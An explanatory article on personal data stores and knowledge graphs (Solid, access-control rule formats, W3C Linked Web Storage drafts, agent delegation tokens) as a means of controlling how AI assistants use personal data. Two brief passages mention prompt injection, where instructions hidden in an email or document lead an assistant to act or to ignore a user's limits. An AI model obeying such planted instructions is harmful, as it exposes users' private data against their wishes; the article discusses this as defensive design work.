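# Personal Data Stores and Personal Knowledge Graphs as a Means of Controlling AI Use of Personal Data

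## Who holds the personal data that AI uses, and the alternative proposed

In the large AI services of 2026, the company that runs the assistant also holds the user's data. A personal data store instead keeps one person's data under that person's control, and applications must request it. Web researchers have worked on the idea since about 2009, at first for social networks and phone apps and more recently for AI. A person keeps messages, health records, purchases and preferences in the store, often as a personal knowledge graph, which is a set of linked facts about people, things and events. For example, a graph might contain the fact "Alice, has shoe size, 39", and Alice decides who may read or change it. An AI assistant, or a company that wants to train a model, requests the parts it needs, and the store checks the request against Alice's rules.

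### Settings and terms

ChatGPT users rely on OpenAI for the model, the application and the storage of their chats. Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination*, describe this arrangement as the default across the web, where a service provider hosts the data behind a user account and people can reach their own data only through interfaces the provider designed. Users' control over their data is limited to the provider's settings and their contract with the provider.

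Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found that all four trained on consumer chats (in Google's case, those of free users) unless the user opted out. Anthropic asked for permission first until September 2025, when it made training the default and extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out. Providers generally do not train on enterprise customers' chats by default. Even if a user has opted out, OpenAI can train on a whole conversation if the user gives one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Google keeps chats that its human reviewers have looked at for up to three years after the user deletes them. In May 2025, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because of a lawsuit in which those users had no part.

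*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied 11 AI providers and found that their privacy policies were vague, about 54% longer than those of earlier software, and written for readers with a college education. It also cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of having their data used for training. Some of the other 93% may not mind, but many respondents misunderstood what opting out or requesting deletion would do, so their not opting out is weak evidence of consent.

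### Training, context and inference

AI companies use personal data in three ways, and a store affects each of them differently.

A company trains a model by adjusting its parameters on a large body of text. One person's contribution ends up spread through the parameters, and nobody can simply remove it. Mireshghallah and Li note that xAI cannot remove data from its Grok models after training on it. A personal data store can therefore help only before training, by withholding data or releasing it on terms. It does nothing about chats the provider already has or posts a company has copied from the public web.

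Software can supply personal data as context by placing facts in the model's input just before it answers, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The facts may come from the user's message, from a search through documents (retrieval-augmented generation), or from assistant memory, which keeps facts about a user for later conversations. A personal data store gives people the most control here because the data must be supplied again each time it is used. If Alice withdraws a permission on Tuesday, the model must answer without that data on Wednesday. The amount of context is growing fast. Since August 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to have ChatGPT act whenever a new Gmail message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, Mithun MK (2026) describes a consultant in Bengaluru whose AI agent summarises his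 email, while another module will track the expiry dates of his groceries.

Derived data are new facts that a model infers about a person from existing data. Mireshghallah and Li treat this inference as a separate harm from leaks, since a model can work out where someone is from a photo that looks anonymous. Because the person never recorded the new fact, it was never in their data store, and the store cannot block its release. The store can only withhold some of the data used to infer it.

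### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Assistant memory became a news story in October 2026. In *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, Werdmuller (2026) quoted the magazine Futurism's summary of a study, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary, ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories on its own, 28% contained personal data as defined by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and 52% contained "psychological insights". These figures match the study, but each is easy to misread.

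Dash and colleagues used data from regular ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use, and had requested a copy of their data under the GDPR and donated it. The team searched 80 people's files for the log entries that ChatGPT's memory tool creates when it saves something, and traced each entry back to the message before it. They found 2,050 memories, from 65 people and 1,058 conversations.

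To decide who had started a memory, the researchers searched the user's message for words like "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 messages matched. They attributed all other memories to ChatGPT, including any that the user had requested in other words. The trigger words listed in the paper are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the true share of memories started by ChatGPT may be somewhat below 96%. It would take hundreds of missed requests to lower that share substantially.

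To get the 28% figure, the team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each memory using the GDPR's definitions. As a check, two researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, agreeing with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time. The share that legally counts as personal data is almost certainly higher, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and nearly every memory in someone's account relates to the account holder. Seven percent of the memories fell into the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health, and 35% of participants had something about their health in memory. However, OpenAI's documentation describes a system that does not save sensitive facts unless the user asks.

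The 52% figure covers memories that describe a state of mind, grouped into seven categories from psychology. Nearly three quarters of these record a desire, which can be as ordinary as a preference or a goal. Others are more personal, such as one noting that the user feels lonely despite having friends and family.

Most memories stay close to what people typed. GPT-4o, this time as judge, rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though a few of the low ratings arose because it could not see files the user had uploaded. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana," a small example of derived data. The team also had other models imitate ChatGPT's memory on about 13,600 of the roughly 23,000 messages. In most of these, GPT-4o had found personal data but ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of memories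 with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The chats therefore contain more personal data than the memories do, and the provider has the chats as well.

The sample is small and mostly American and European, and the memory system has changed since the study. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new design called Dreaming, which revises memories as time passes (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (Tech Times, 2026) adds that Dreaming synthesises memories from past chats automatically, and that deleting a chat does not erase what ChatGPT derived from it. Anyone who repeated the study now would probably find it harder to trace a memory to a single message.

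### Separating the data from the application and the model

The alternative separates the data, the application and the model. The data sits in a store that the person has chosen. The application is a separate program, which may come from anyone, and the model is another component that the application calls. Neither the application's maker nor the AI provider starts out with any of the data. Each must request access, which the person can grant or refuse. A grant is a recorded permission to perform stated operations on stated data. *One Small Step for the Web…* (Berners-Lee, 2018), in which the web's inventor describes his project Solid, promised every user a choice of where to keep data, who can access which parts of it, and which apps to use. Interoperable Europe, an EU site, illustrates the separation of data from apps by remarking that nobody has "Instagram photos", only photos.

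This separation would let a person change AI assistants and keep the memory. Ibáñez and colleagues also see a technical benefit, because rules about use are simpler to apply when they are kept with the data and the store can check them there. The weak point is when a model reads the data, since few people can run a leading model at home and the data therefore has to be sent to the AI provider, which then has a copy.

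### From openPDS to personal knowledge graphs

Muni Town's *Personal data storage is an idea whose time has come* traces the web version of the idea to a 2009 note in which Berners-Lee proposed making storage a commodity, independent of the applications that use it. In *openPDS*, de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014) proposed a stricter system for phone metadata such as locations and call logs. A music app, for example, would install code inside the person's store that reads the raw data there and returns only the name of the next song. They tested the system for a month with people who had diagnoses such as depression and with a control group, and had a second study under way with 70 young parents in Trento. They also noted that users wait for compatible services while services wait for users.

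Haddadi, Howard and colleagues (2015), in *Personal Data*, objected that existing platforms put everything in the cloud, where people had to trust the host. Their Databox would live at least partly on a device in the home. It was meant to let people see, understand and act on data about themselves, and keep renegotiating its use, because most personal data also concerns other people, as a household's energy bill does. In the version that *Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things* (2018) describes, each app declared the data it needed, ran on the box after the user approved it, and left a log of what it did. The 2015 paper reported that one of the researchers tried to gather their own digital traces and ended up with a partial collection of 55 gigabytes in a jumble of formats. The team also judged that no earlier system of this kind had really succeeded.

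Solid, which keeps each person's data in a "pod", received funding in 2015, and in 2018 Berners-Lee founded a company, Inrupt, to support it. Meyer (2020) reported in *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee’s Solid data-privacy project enters the real world* that the BBC and Britain's National Health Service were among the early adopters of its first version for organisations. Muni Town admires the project but concedes that it has not reached mainstream use on the web. It points to a different protocol, the one behind the social network Bluesky, which keeps the posts, likes and follows of more than 30 million people in personal data servers. Personal knowledge graphs came from research on search and recommendation, where the term often meant a company's graph of one customer's interests. Skjæveland, Balog and colleagues (2023) rejected that usage in *An Ecosystem for Personal Knowledge Graphs* and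 made the individual's control over reading and writing the defining feature. They credit Solid with handling ownership but find it weak on combining sources and on ease of operation.

### A patient's graph

Ibáñez and colleagues connected these strands to AI in a 2023 research agenda. Their goal is self-determination, meaning that people know who knows what about them and can influence how others process it. Under the headings of trust, accountability and autonomy, they call for work on machine-readable rules, decentralised infrastructure, managing graphs across many holders, and AI that can explain its answers by reasoning over a graph. The paper lists 20 open problems but does not build a system or discuss how mature the existing tools are.

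Its running example comes from health care. A person with diabetes keeps a graph of symptoms, treatments and reactions, and a connected device can add blood sugar readings. A health assistant reads the graph and gives advice. The person then shares a chosen part of the graph with a diabetes community, to which doctors also contribute. The community merges the contributions and runs AI services on the result, for instance to judge whether a treatment that helped one member might help another. Companies and public bodies negotiate for access so they can train their own models.

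The person's rules differ by recipient. The community is allowed to receive the blood sugar readings and the assistant's output. Medical research institutions are allowed to receive and pass on only anonymised aggregates. A pharmaceutical company must make contact and negotiate before it uses anything in clinical studies. Software would compare a company's declared purpose with these rules. If they matched, the processing could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. If not, a negotiation program would look for terms that both sides accept.

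The example is most convincing where the assistant reads the graph, since it has to return for every new question. It is less convincing once the community has merged the readings and a company has trained a model on them, because a patient's change of mind would then have to reach the shared graph and the model. The community may also require specific data as a condition of joining, which puts a patient who needs its help in much the same position as a ChatGPT user facing OpenAI's terms. Ibáñez and colleagues say that the practicality, performance and scalability of the enforcement methods are still unknown.

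### What "control" means

Advocates of personal data stores promise "control" without distinguishing the abilities it covers. There are at least six, and a system can provide some without the others.

| Ability | What the person can do | In the diabetes example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Find out what data exists, who has read it and what they derived from it | Which companies have read the blood sugar readings? |
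| Permitting | Admit or refuse a requester, for stated data | The community gets readings but no genetic data |
| Limiting purpose | Bind a requester to certain uses after it has read the data | Research, but no insurance pricing |
| Revoking | End a permission, so that further reads fail | The patient leaves the community |
| Deleting | Have copies and derived data erased | The community removes old readings from its graph |
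| Moving | Take the data elsewhere in a usable form | A new assistant picks up the same history |

Access control covers who may see the data, and the store can enforce it by itself when a request arrives. Limiting the purpose requires usage control, which covers what happens to the data afterward, usually on someone else's computer. Revoking access is also easy to confuse with deleting data. Haddadi and colleagues observed that withdrawing access is fairly simple as long as the processing stays local and nobody takes copies. Once a third party has a copy, the person depends on that party's cooperation to delete it.

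ChatGPT gives users uneven control over their personal data. They can read a summary of what it remembers, but AI Toolbox (2026), a vendor that checked its guide against OpenAI's help pages in September, notes that the summary may not include everything the memory can draw on. Users control what their data is used for largely through one setting, "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may train on chats and saved memories. If users turn off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what it remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. Moving data from one assistant to another has barely begun. Participants in the memory study could obtain their chats by invoking the GDPR, but an archive of old conversations is of little use to a new assistant until somebody turns it into facts that the assistant can look up.

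## How a personal data store identifies a requester and grants access

A store must identify a requester before it can apply its owner's rules. Suppose Alice uses an AI assistant from one company, keeps her calendar in a Solid pod at a second company and logs in through a third. When she asks the assistant whether she is free on Thursday, it has to get her calendar from a server where it has no account or contract.

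### One request, step by step

Solid identifies Alice by a WebID, a web address that stands for a person, an organisation or a program. Opening the address returns a short profile written as triples. Under the Solid Community Group's *Solid Protocol* (2024), one of those triples can give the location of her store, so the assistant can find the store from her WebID alone.

Next, Alice logs in. Solid uses OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. The assistant sends her to her identity provider, which may be a company or a server she runs herself. The provider issues an identity token, a signed statement that contains her WebID, the provider's address, the application that asked for the login and an expiry time. It also contains the fingerprint of a cryptographic key that the application holds. The application must prove it has the key whenever it uses the token,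 so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

A dishonest provider could issue a token in Alice's name, and the store has no agreed list of honest providers. To prevent this, the Solid Community Group's *Solid-OIDC* (2022) requires her profile to list the providers she trusts. The server that receives a token checks the profile and rejects the token if its provider is not listed. However, anyone who can edit the profile can add their own provider and log in as her.

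The assistant now requests the calendar without any credentials. The server refuses and sends back the address of its authorization server, the component that issues access tokens. The assistant exchanges the identity token there for an access token. This part follows OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password.

The assistant repeats its request with the access token attached. *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* (2026), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) draft that takes Solid as a starting point, lists the checks the store then makes. The store verifies the token's signature, confirms that the expected authorization server issued the token for this store, and checks that the token has not expired. Then it looks up the rule for the calendar. If the rule allows reading, the store returns the file. Otherwise it returns a "forbidden"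 error, or "not found" if even the file's existence is sensitive.

The token in that draft identifies the requester and need not contain any permissions. The store checks the rule at every request, so if Alice withdraws her permission, the assistant's next read fails even though its token is still valid. W3C also recommends that tokens expire within 300 seconds, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one.

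### Two ways to write the rule

Solid has two rule formats. A server must support at least one of them, and an application has to handle both. The older format, Web Access Control (WAC), keeps the rules for a file in a small companion file of triples. This rule lets the assistant read Alice's calendar (the prefixes `acl:` and `ex:` stand for longer web addresses):

```
ex:rule1
  a acl:Authorization ;
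  acl:agent    ex:assistant ;
  acl:accessTo ex:calendar ;
  acl:mode     acl:Read .
```

The second line marks this as a permission, and the others name the requester, the file and the operation. WAC has three more modes: Write, Append (adding without removing anything) and Control, which allows reading and changing the access rules. An app with Control over a file can give itself every other permission.

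WAC rules can grant access but not deny it. The assistant can read nothing else only because no other rule grants it access. A broader rule, such as one that opens a folder to everybody who logs in, would let it read more. Under W3C's vocabulary for these rules, a file with no rules of its own inherits them from the nearest folder above it that has some. Once the calendar has its own rules, the folder's rules no longer apply to it, so Alice must also write a rule for herself or her other apps will lose access to it.

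The second format is in the Solid Community Group's *Access Control Policy (ACP)*. An ACP rule can test which application made the request and which provider vouched for the login, as well as who the user is:

```
ex:calendarRules
  acp:resource      ex:calendar ;
  acp:accessControl ex:calendarControl .

ex:calendarControl
  acp:apply ex:assistantReads .

ex:assistantReads
  acp:allow acl:Read ;
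  acp:allOf ex:throughAssistant .

ex:throughAssistant
  acp:agent  ex:alice ;
  acp:client ex:assistantApp ;
  acp:issuer ex:loginProvider .
```

From top to bottom, the four blocks link the calendar to a control, the control to a policy, and the policy to the conditions it checks. The policy allows reading if all three conditions hold: the user is Alice, the application is the assistant, and her usual provider confirmed the login. An ACP rule can also require a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement such as proof that the requester is a doctor.

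This rule does not yet confine the assistant to the calendar. Here the assistant logs in as Alice, and she presumably has a general rule that lets her read and write everything in her own store. Under that rule, the assistant can too. ACP does let her write denials, which always override permissions, but denying the assistant the whole store would also block the calendar, because ACP combines a file's own rules with those that the folders above it pass down. The better fix is to put an exception in her general rule:

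```
acp:allow  acl:Read, acl:Write ;
acp:allOf  [ a acp:Matcher ; acp:agent  ex:alice ] ;
acp:noneOf [ a acp:Matcher ; acp:client ex:assistantApp ]
```

The general rule no longer applies when she uses the assistant, so only the calendar rule is left. Few people would work this out for themselves, so in practice the software that writes the rules has to get it right. Inrupt's *Access Control Policies*, written for developers, describes access grants as the usual way for users to share data and ACP as an option for more complicated cases. According to Inrupt's *Access Control Policy (ACP)*, no one can access a file unless a policy applies to it, and a server setting determines which applications may write policies.

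The Solid community seems to be moving toward ACP. The Solid Community Group's *Solid26*, the first annual release of the specifications, came out in spring 2026 to give developers a stable version to build on. It includes version 0.9.0 of ACP and does not name WAC among its core documents, but servers that use only WAC still conform to the Solid Protocol.

### Linked Web Storage

Solid's specifications come from a community group and are not W3C standards. W3C's *Linked Web Storage Working Group Charter* (2024) set up a separate group to write a standard, with the Solid Protocol as an input and WAC, ACP and Solid-OIDC as documents it might adopt. Under the charter, the standard was due on 8 September 2026. The first public draft appeared on 31 March 2026, about a year late, and W3C published another working draft on 23 November. Before the protocol can become a standard, every feature needs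 at least two independent implementations that work together.

The November draft standardises how an application finds a store's services, how folders work, how to create, read, update and delete files, and how to receive notice of changes. It also defines a common form for access requests and grants. An application's request lists the operations it wants to perform and, optionally, the files, a purpose and an end date. Alice can reply with a grant that allows less. In W3C's example, an agent requests permission to read and create files in a projects folder until June, and the grant allows only reading.

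In this design, a grant records what Alice agreed to, and the assistant does not present it to the store to gain access. When Alice creates or deletes a grant, the server must change its underlying access rules to match. The draft lets each server choose how to do this, so it requires neither WAC nor ACP. Grants can also limit access by application, file format, type of content or purpose, though the store relies on the requester to state its purpose truthfully.

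In March the core specification described the token exchange in full, but by November it referred readers to a separate Linked Web Storage OAuth Profile, which servers and applications must also follow. The login methods are also in separate drafts. *LWS 1.0 Authentication Suite* (Coburn, 2026) adapts OpenID Connect and, much like Solid, requires the user's identity document to identify the provider as trusted. Coburn notes that whoever hosts that document can see which servers are checking Alice's logins, and when. Coburn also drafted a version for SAML 2.0, an older login standard common in large organisations. W3C's *Linked Web Storage Working Group* lists another for clients that can sign their own identity tokens, which might suit an assistant that runs without a browser.

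Linked Web Storage will break some Solid applications. In Solid, a file's address shows which folder it is in, and an application can go up the address to find the root of the store. In Linked Web Storage, the address is independent of the folder. A Solid application can choose the address of a new file, and the server creates any missing folders. Under Linked Web Storage, the server assigns the address, and the folder must already exist. The two protocols also require different formats for partial edits. *Solid26* acknowledges that there will be breaking changes. It expects Linked Web Storage to cover only a subset of what Solid does and later Solid releases to build on it.

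The November draft's section on portability, meant to help people change storage providers, is still blank. This is a serious gap, because being able to move is one of the main attractions of a personal data store. With a common way of reading and writing files, a program can copy them from one store to another. But links to the old addresses may break, and each grant names the store it applies to, so somebody would have to reissue the grants.

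### When the requester is an assistant

The tokens in Solid and Linked Web Storage identify a user and an application. That was enough when applications acted only while people were using them. An AI assistant may act hours after the user's last instruction, pass part of a task to other agents, or follow instructions that a stranger hid in an email. The store cannot determine from the token whether any of these led to a request.

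Giving the assistant its own WebID, as in the WAC rule above, makes its requests easy to recognise but does not identify the user it is working for. If one assistant with one WebID serves a million people, Alice's rule admits it on behalf of any of them, so Bob could ask it what is in Alice's calendar. The store would then depend on the AI provider to prevent one user from reaching another's data. A separate identity for each user's assistant would help, and so would a token that names both Alice and the assistant.

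WAC has two older features that come close, but neither is adequate. One checks which website a browser app came from, and W3C's vocabulary requires that both the user and the website have access. But an assistant on a company's server doesn't run in a browser, so nothing ensures that it reports its website truthfully. The Solid Community Group's *Web Access Control* (2022) notes that the check is not intended to identify applications. In an early version, Solid's *Web Access Control (WAC)* (2016), a request that named no website passed once the server had accepted the user. The other feature, a "delegates" property, lets Alice state that Bob acts on her behalf, but it has no field for what Bob may do or for how long.

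*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller solution that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect to use three tokens. The first is the existing token that identifies the user. The second identifies and describes the agent. The third, a delegation token, links the other two and records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A store could then check that the request comes from the agent Alice chose and that reading the calendar is within the limits she set. Its log could also show which agent acted for whom.

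South and colleagues also propose translating a user's instructions into structured permissions that ordinary software can check. People would like to tell an assistant "help me plan my week, but stay out of my medical stuff", but a model can misread that instruction, or a malicious document can cause the model to ignore it. Under the proposal, a model can help draft the permissions, and the store then enforces them without using the model. The translation can still be wrong, so the user would have to review it. The paper is a design proposal, and whether people would notice mistakes in permissions that a model drafted for them is an open question.

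The token exchange in W3C's March draft already uses RFC 8693, an OAuth extension with an optional "actor" field that identifies a party acting for the user named in the token. These fields can nest, so a token can record that Alice's assistant passed a task to a second agent. However, the draft does not require access tokens to include the actor field. Two Linked Web Storage servers could therefore both follow the draft while only one of them distinguished Alice from her assistant.

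Limiting an assistant's access also requires a precise way to request it. Traditional OAuth permissions are short labels such as "calendar.read", and each service defines its own. RFC 9396, a 2023 extension to OAuth, replaces the label with a structured description that can list the type of data, the permitted actions and the location. PDP-Connect adapts OAuth 2.0 and RFC 9396 to personal data. With this kind of request, an assistant could ask to read only this week's calendar events instead of the whole calendar account. The store must still be able to pick out those events, which a Solid server cannot do if it treats the calendar as one file.

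### Bluesky and ActivityPods

Some personal data stores are public by default. On Bluesky's AT Protocol, anyone may copy the repository that holds an account's posts, likes and follows, and the login controls only who can write to it. This suits a social network, where search engines and feeds need to read everybody's posts, and it lets people change servers without losing their identity. An application would need to encrypt Alice's calendar or store it somewhere else to keep it private.

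ActivityPods combines Solid pods with ActivityPub, the protocol that connects Mastodon and similar social networks. It uses WAC rules, and data is private until the owner shares it with particular people. The owner's basic profile has to be readable so that other servers can deliver messages. ActivityPods is a much better starting point than Bluesky's AT Protocol for an assistant that needs private data, but the AT Protocol is simpler for public posts because anyone can read them without permission.

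### Whole files, visible names and the operator

WAC and ACP attach rules to files and folders. If Alice's calendar is one file, an assistant that only needs to know when she is free also learns about her appointments with a therapist. She could keep a second file that contains only busy times, but some program would have to read the full calendar to keep that file up to date. The problem is worse for a personal knowledge graph, because one file may hold triples about her health, her friends and her shoe size, and neither WAC nor ACP can apply a rule to a single triple. Linked Web Storage can limit a grant to files of a certain type, such as songs or playlists, but this helps only if each file holds one type of data.

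Folder listings can also reveal private information. In Solid, a folder's listing includes every item in it, and the specification recommends giving each item's size and the date it last changed. The November draft of Linked Web Storage requires a server to list the items that the requester can read and permits it to list the others. An assistant with access to a health folder might therefore see a file called "biopsy-result.pdf", and when it last changed, without being able to open it. Random addresses would hide such names. Linked Web Storage allows them, but it also lets servers build addresses from names that applications suggest.

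Moving a file can change who can access it, even if no one edits a rule. If Alice moves a letter from a private folder into one she shares with her assistant, the letter may inherit the shared folder's permissions. The draft warns about this and leaves it to each server to show her the change.

Finally, whoever runs the server can usually read everything on it, because encrypted connections protect data only while it travels and the Solid Protocol requires servers to work with the contents of files. For example, when an application asks to change a triple, the server has to find that triple in the file. Alice could encrypt her files before uploading them, but then the server could no longer edit or search them, and she would have to give the assistant a key. She could run the server herself, but few people want to do that. Otherwise she has to trust the host, an objection Haddadi and colleagues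 raised in 2015, though she can choose a host that does not also sell the assistant.

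## How personal data is turned into a knowledge graph

Solid's access rules apply to whole files, so an assistant that reads Alice's calendar also sees her therapy appointments. A personal knowledge graph represents calendars, messages and medical records as triples, and a store can in principle apply a rule to each triple. Most personal data consists of text, photos and app logs, so a program has to convert it into triples first, and language models now do much of this conversion.

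### Two definitions

*The EpisTwin* (Servedio, Aghilar et al., 2026) describes a system that builds a graph from the data in a person's phone apps. The paper defines a personal knowledge graph as G = (N, R, T), where N is a set of nodes, R a set of relations and T a set of triples. A node can be an entity such as a person or an event, a literal such as a date or a number, or a blank node, which stands for something without a name of its own. Each triple (h, r, t) links a head h to a tail t through a relation r. One entity, u, represents the owner, and a path of triples must lead from u to every tail. No triple can have u as its tail, so "Dr Lee, treats, Alice" would have to become "Alice, has doctor, Dr Lee".

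The requirement that everything in the graph connect to its owner comes from Balog and Kenter, who in 2019 described a "spiderweb" with the user at its centre. Skjæveland and colleagues define the graph by the owner's control over it, meaning full access and the exclusive right to give others access to any part. Under this definition the graph can contain anything, even the fact that Oslo is the capital of Norway, because a fact becomes personal when the owner chooses to keep it. Servedio and colleagues require both connection to the owner and control by the owner.

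For control over AI, who administers the graph matters much more than its layout. An advertising company's profile of Alice could have a perfect spiderweb layout even if she has never seen it. Balog and Kenter assumed, according to Skjæveland and colleagues, that the individual creates and maintains the graph, but the layout does not ensure this.

### From records to triples

EpisTwin treats every photo, note or calendar entry as a package containing its source app, metadata and, usually, some content. Fixed rules turn the metadata into triples, so an event's start time should be preserved intact. Turning content into triples takes more guesswork, with one model captioning each photo and another writing triples from the captions and the text of notes. Solid has no equivalent step, and Skjæveland and colleagues note that it does not fill a pod automatically, least of all from free text.

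The program must also recognise people and things. The method in *Life-Bench* (2026) makes two passes over a person's photos and records. The first builds a graph of people and things, with links to their pictures, and the second adds dated events and attaches them to the people already in the graph. In both passes the model lists candidate items before it writes any triples, and it can only connect items on that list.

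The program has to determine whether "Dr Lee" in the calendar and "Hannah Lee" in the contacts are the same person. For public things, it can look up a shared identifier. *From "Strings" to "Things" for Personal Knowledge Graphs* (Dasgupta, Spadea and Seneviratne, 2026) matches film titles to Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, where *The Godfather* has the identifier Q47703, but Wikidata has no identifier for "my mom". Once the names match, removing duplicates is easy because two identical triples collapse into one, whereas merging two text summaries takes another call to a model. A wrong merge does more harm than a duplicate. If the program confuses Alice's doctor with a colleague called Lee, a permission that covers the colleague may also expose data about the doctor.

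Relations also need agreed names, which a shared vocabulary supplies. Dasgupta and colleagues' vocabulary has five relations for films, including `pkg:hasSeen` and `pkg:wasSuggested`. Their sample query, meant to find films that someone suggested and the user has not seen, instead uses `pkg:seen` and `pkg:suggested`, so it would find nothing in a graph that follows their vocabulary. Separate companies whose apps share a store are likely to make this mistake often, since one team made it within a single paper.

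Finally, the program should record where, when and how it obtained each triple. Skjæveland and colleagues expect this information to take up far more space than the facts. A fitness assistant, for example, should give more weight to a preference that the owner stated than to one that software inferred from YouTube viewing.

Dasgupta and colleagues also measured how much small models miss by running open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters on ReDial, a set of 11,348 conversations about films. The conversations are annotated with which films each speaker had liked, seen or been suggested. The best model, Gemma-3 12B with five worked examples in its prompt, got about 90% of its triples right but found only 52% of the annotated ones. It did best on likes and worst on suggestions, where it had to keep track of who had mentioned a film first.

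An incomplete graph can still be useful. A small recommendation model trained on triples from the one-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.184 on F1, which combines accuracy and completeness, against 0.209 with the human annotations. A phone can run a Gemma model of that size, so Alice might not have to send her chats to an AI provider to build the graph. But this test covered five relations about films, which is an easy case. Servedio and colleagues, who cover seven apps, report that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters struggle to keep to a strict format.

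### Adding a preference in plain words

Owners can also write to the graph directly. *PKG API* (Bernard, Kostric and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that accepts sentences such as "I dislike all movies with the actor Tom Cruise". A language model classifies the sentence as a request to add information rather than retrieve or delete it. It splits the sentence into "I", "dislike" and "all movies with the actor Tom Cruise", and marks the preference as negative (−1). Another program then looks for public identifiers and finds one for Tom Cruise but none for the whole phrase, so the tool creates a new concept and links it to Tom Cruise, to "actor" and to the broader category "movie".

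The graph keeps the original sentence, its author, the time and the place. The preference is a separate entry that points back to the sentence, so a better model could later reprocess it and correct the entry. For each sentence, the graph also lists the services that may read it (in the example, MovieBot and IMDB) and those that may change it (only MovieBot). Neither of Solid's rule formats can be that specific. However, the lists use plain names where Solid would use verifiable identities.

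The new concept does not list the films it covers, so a recommendation program would still have to work out that it includes *Top Gun*. Bernard and colleagues chose small open models over GPT-4 for privacy, but they do not report how often those models interpret a sentence correctly. This omission matters because a misreading could delete an entry when the owner meant to add one.

### Sharing glucose readings but not the diagnosis

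Suppose Alice has type 2 diabetes and wears a glucose sensor, much like the patient in Ibáñez and colleagues' scenario. Her graph might contain these eight triples:

| | Head | Relation | Tail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | has reading | Reading 1 | Sensor app |
| 2 | Reading 1 | type | Glucose reading | Sensor app |
| 3 | Reading 1 | value | 11.8 mmol/L | Sensor app |
| 4 | Reading 1 | taken at | 2 December 2026, 06:50 | Sensor app |
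| 5 | Reading 1 | recorded by | Glucose sensor | Sensor app |
| 6 | Alice | has diagnosis | Diagnosis 1 | Clinic letter |
| 7 | Diagnosis 1 | condition | Type 2 diabetes | Clinic letter |
| 8 | Alice | takes | Metformin | Pharmacy record |

She wants a meal-planning assistant to see her readings but not her diagnosis. Her store could give it only the result of the following query in SPARQL, W3C's query language for graphs:

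```
CONSTRUCT { ?reading ?relation ?value }
WHERE {
  ex:alice  ex:hasReading  ?reading .
  ?reading  a              ex:GlucoseReading ;
            ?relation      ?value .
}
```

The lines under `WHERE` find Alice's readings, keep those of the type "glucose reading" and collect every triple that starts from one of them. The `CONSTRUCT` line returns those triples, so the assistant receives triples 2 to 5. If Alice had instead written a rule to share everything except diagnoses, the assistant would also have received triple 8, which could reveal that she has diabetes because metformin is a diabetes drug.

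The assistant can still guess the diagnosis Alice wants to hide. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose is repeatedly 7.0 mmol/L or higher, so a week of pre-breakfast readings like this one would leave little doubt. If Alice removed the values, the sensor would still strongly suggest diabetes. No rule about triples can prevent this, because the readings she wants to share are evidence of the diagnosis.

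Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of guessing in *MemCut*. They wrote 456 secrets into 15 long conversations, each with a trail of about eight messages that together implied the secret, though no single message gave it away. They then deleted the message that stated the secret and every memory derived from it, which leaves a reader in much the same position as withholding that message would. A model given what was left of the trail recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets. After the same model chose ten more messages to delete, it still recovered 39% to 76%.

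Every secret was designed to have a trail, so these odds don't apply to an arbitrary fact about a real person. Deleting three messages from the trail would have hidden the secret on average, but the software could not reliably find the right three. It searched for text that resembled the secret, and some of the hardest secrets to hide depended on chains of unrelated records. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names its owner, and a dinner record names the owner's spouse.

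None of the five memory designs in the test was a graph. A graph might help with such chains, since a program could follow the links and warn Alice before she shares a record. However, a requester could follow the same links. The program would not catch the glucose readings unless it also had the medical knowledge.

### Why a pod is not automatically a graph

Some developers regard a Solid pod as a knowledge graph because it can already hold triples. In *A Vision for Personal Knowledge Graphs*, a discussion on the Solid forum, Angelo argues that linked data in a pod forms a graph regardless of how the server stores it. Others in the discussion wanted to get rid of documents, because an application can fetch a triple only by fetching the document that contains it.

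*What's in a Pod?* (Dedecker, Slabbinck and colleagues, 2022) explains why this causes trouble. An address book app works best with one document per person, while a birthday app works best with one per month. If the address book app sets the layout, the birthday app has to follow it and also receives everyone's phone number. Apps then depend on each other's document layouts, although Solid was meant to make data independent of apps. The paper's medical example has the same problem as Alice's calendar file, since one blood test document contains both vitamin levels and an HIV result. Splitting it up would leave the patient with many tiny files to manage.

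They propose treating the graph itself as the pod and generating documents from it on request, much as the glucose query does. Both apps would then get the layouts they need from the same triples. A colleague who also plays badminton could appear in a work folder and a sports folder, each with its own permissions. Individual triples could carry their own rules and information about where they came from and how far they can be trusted.

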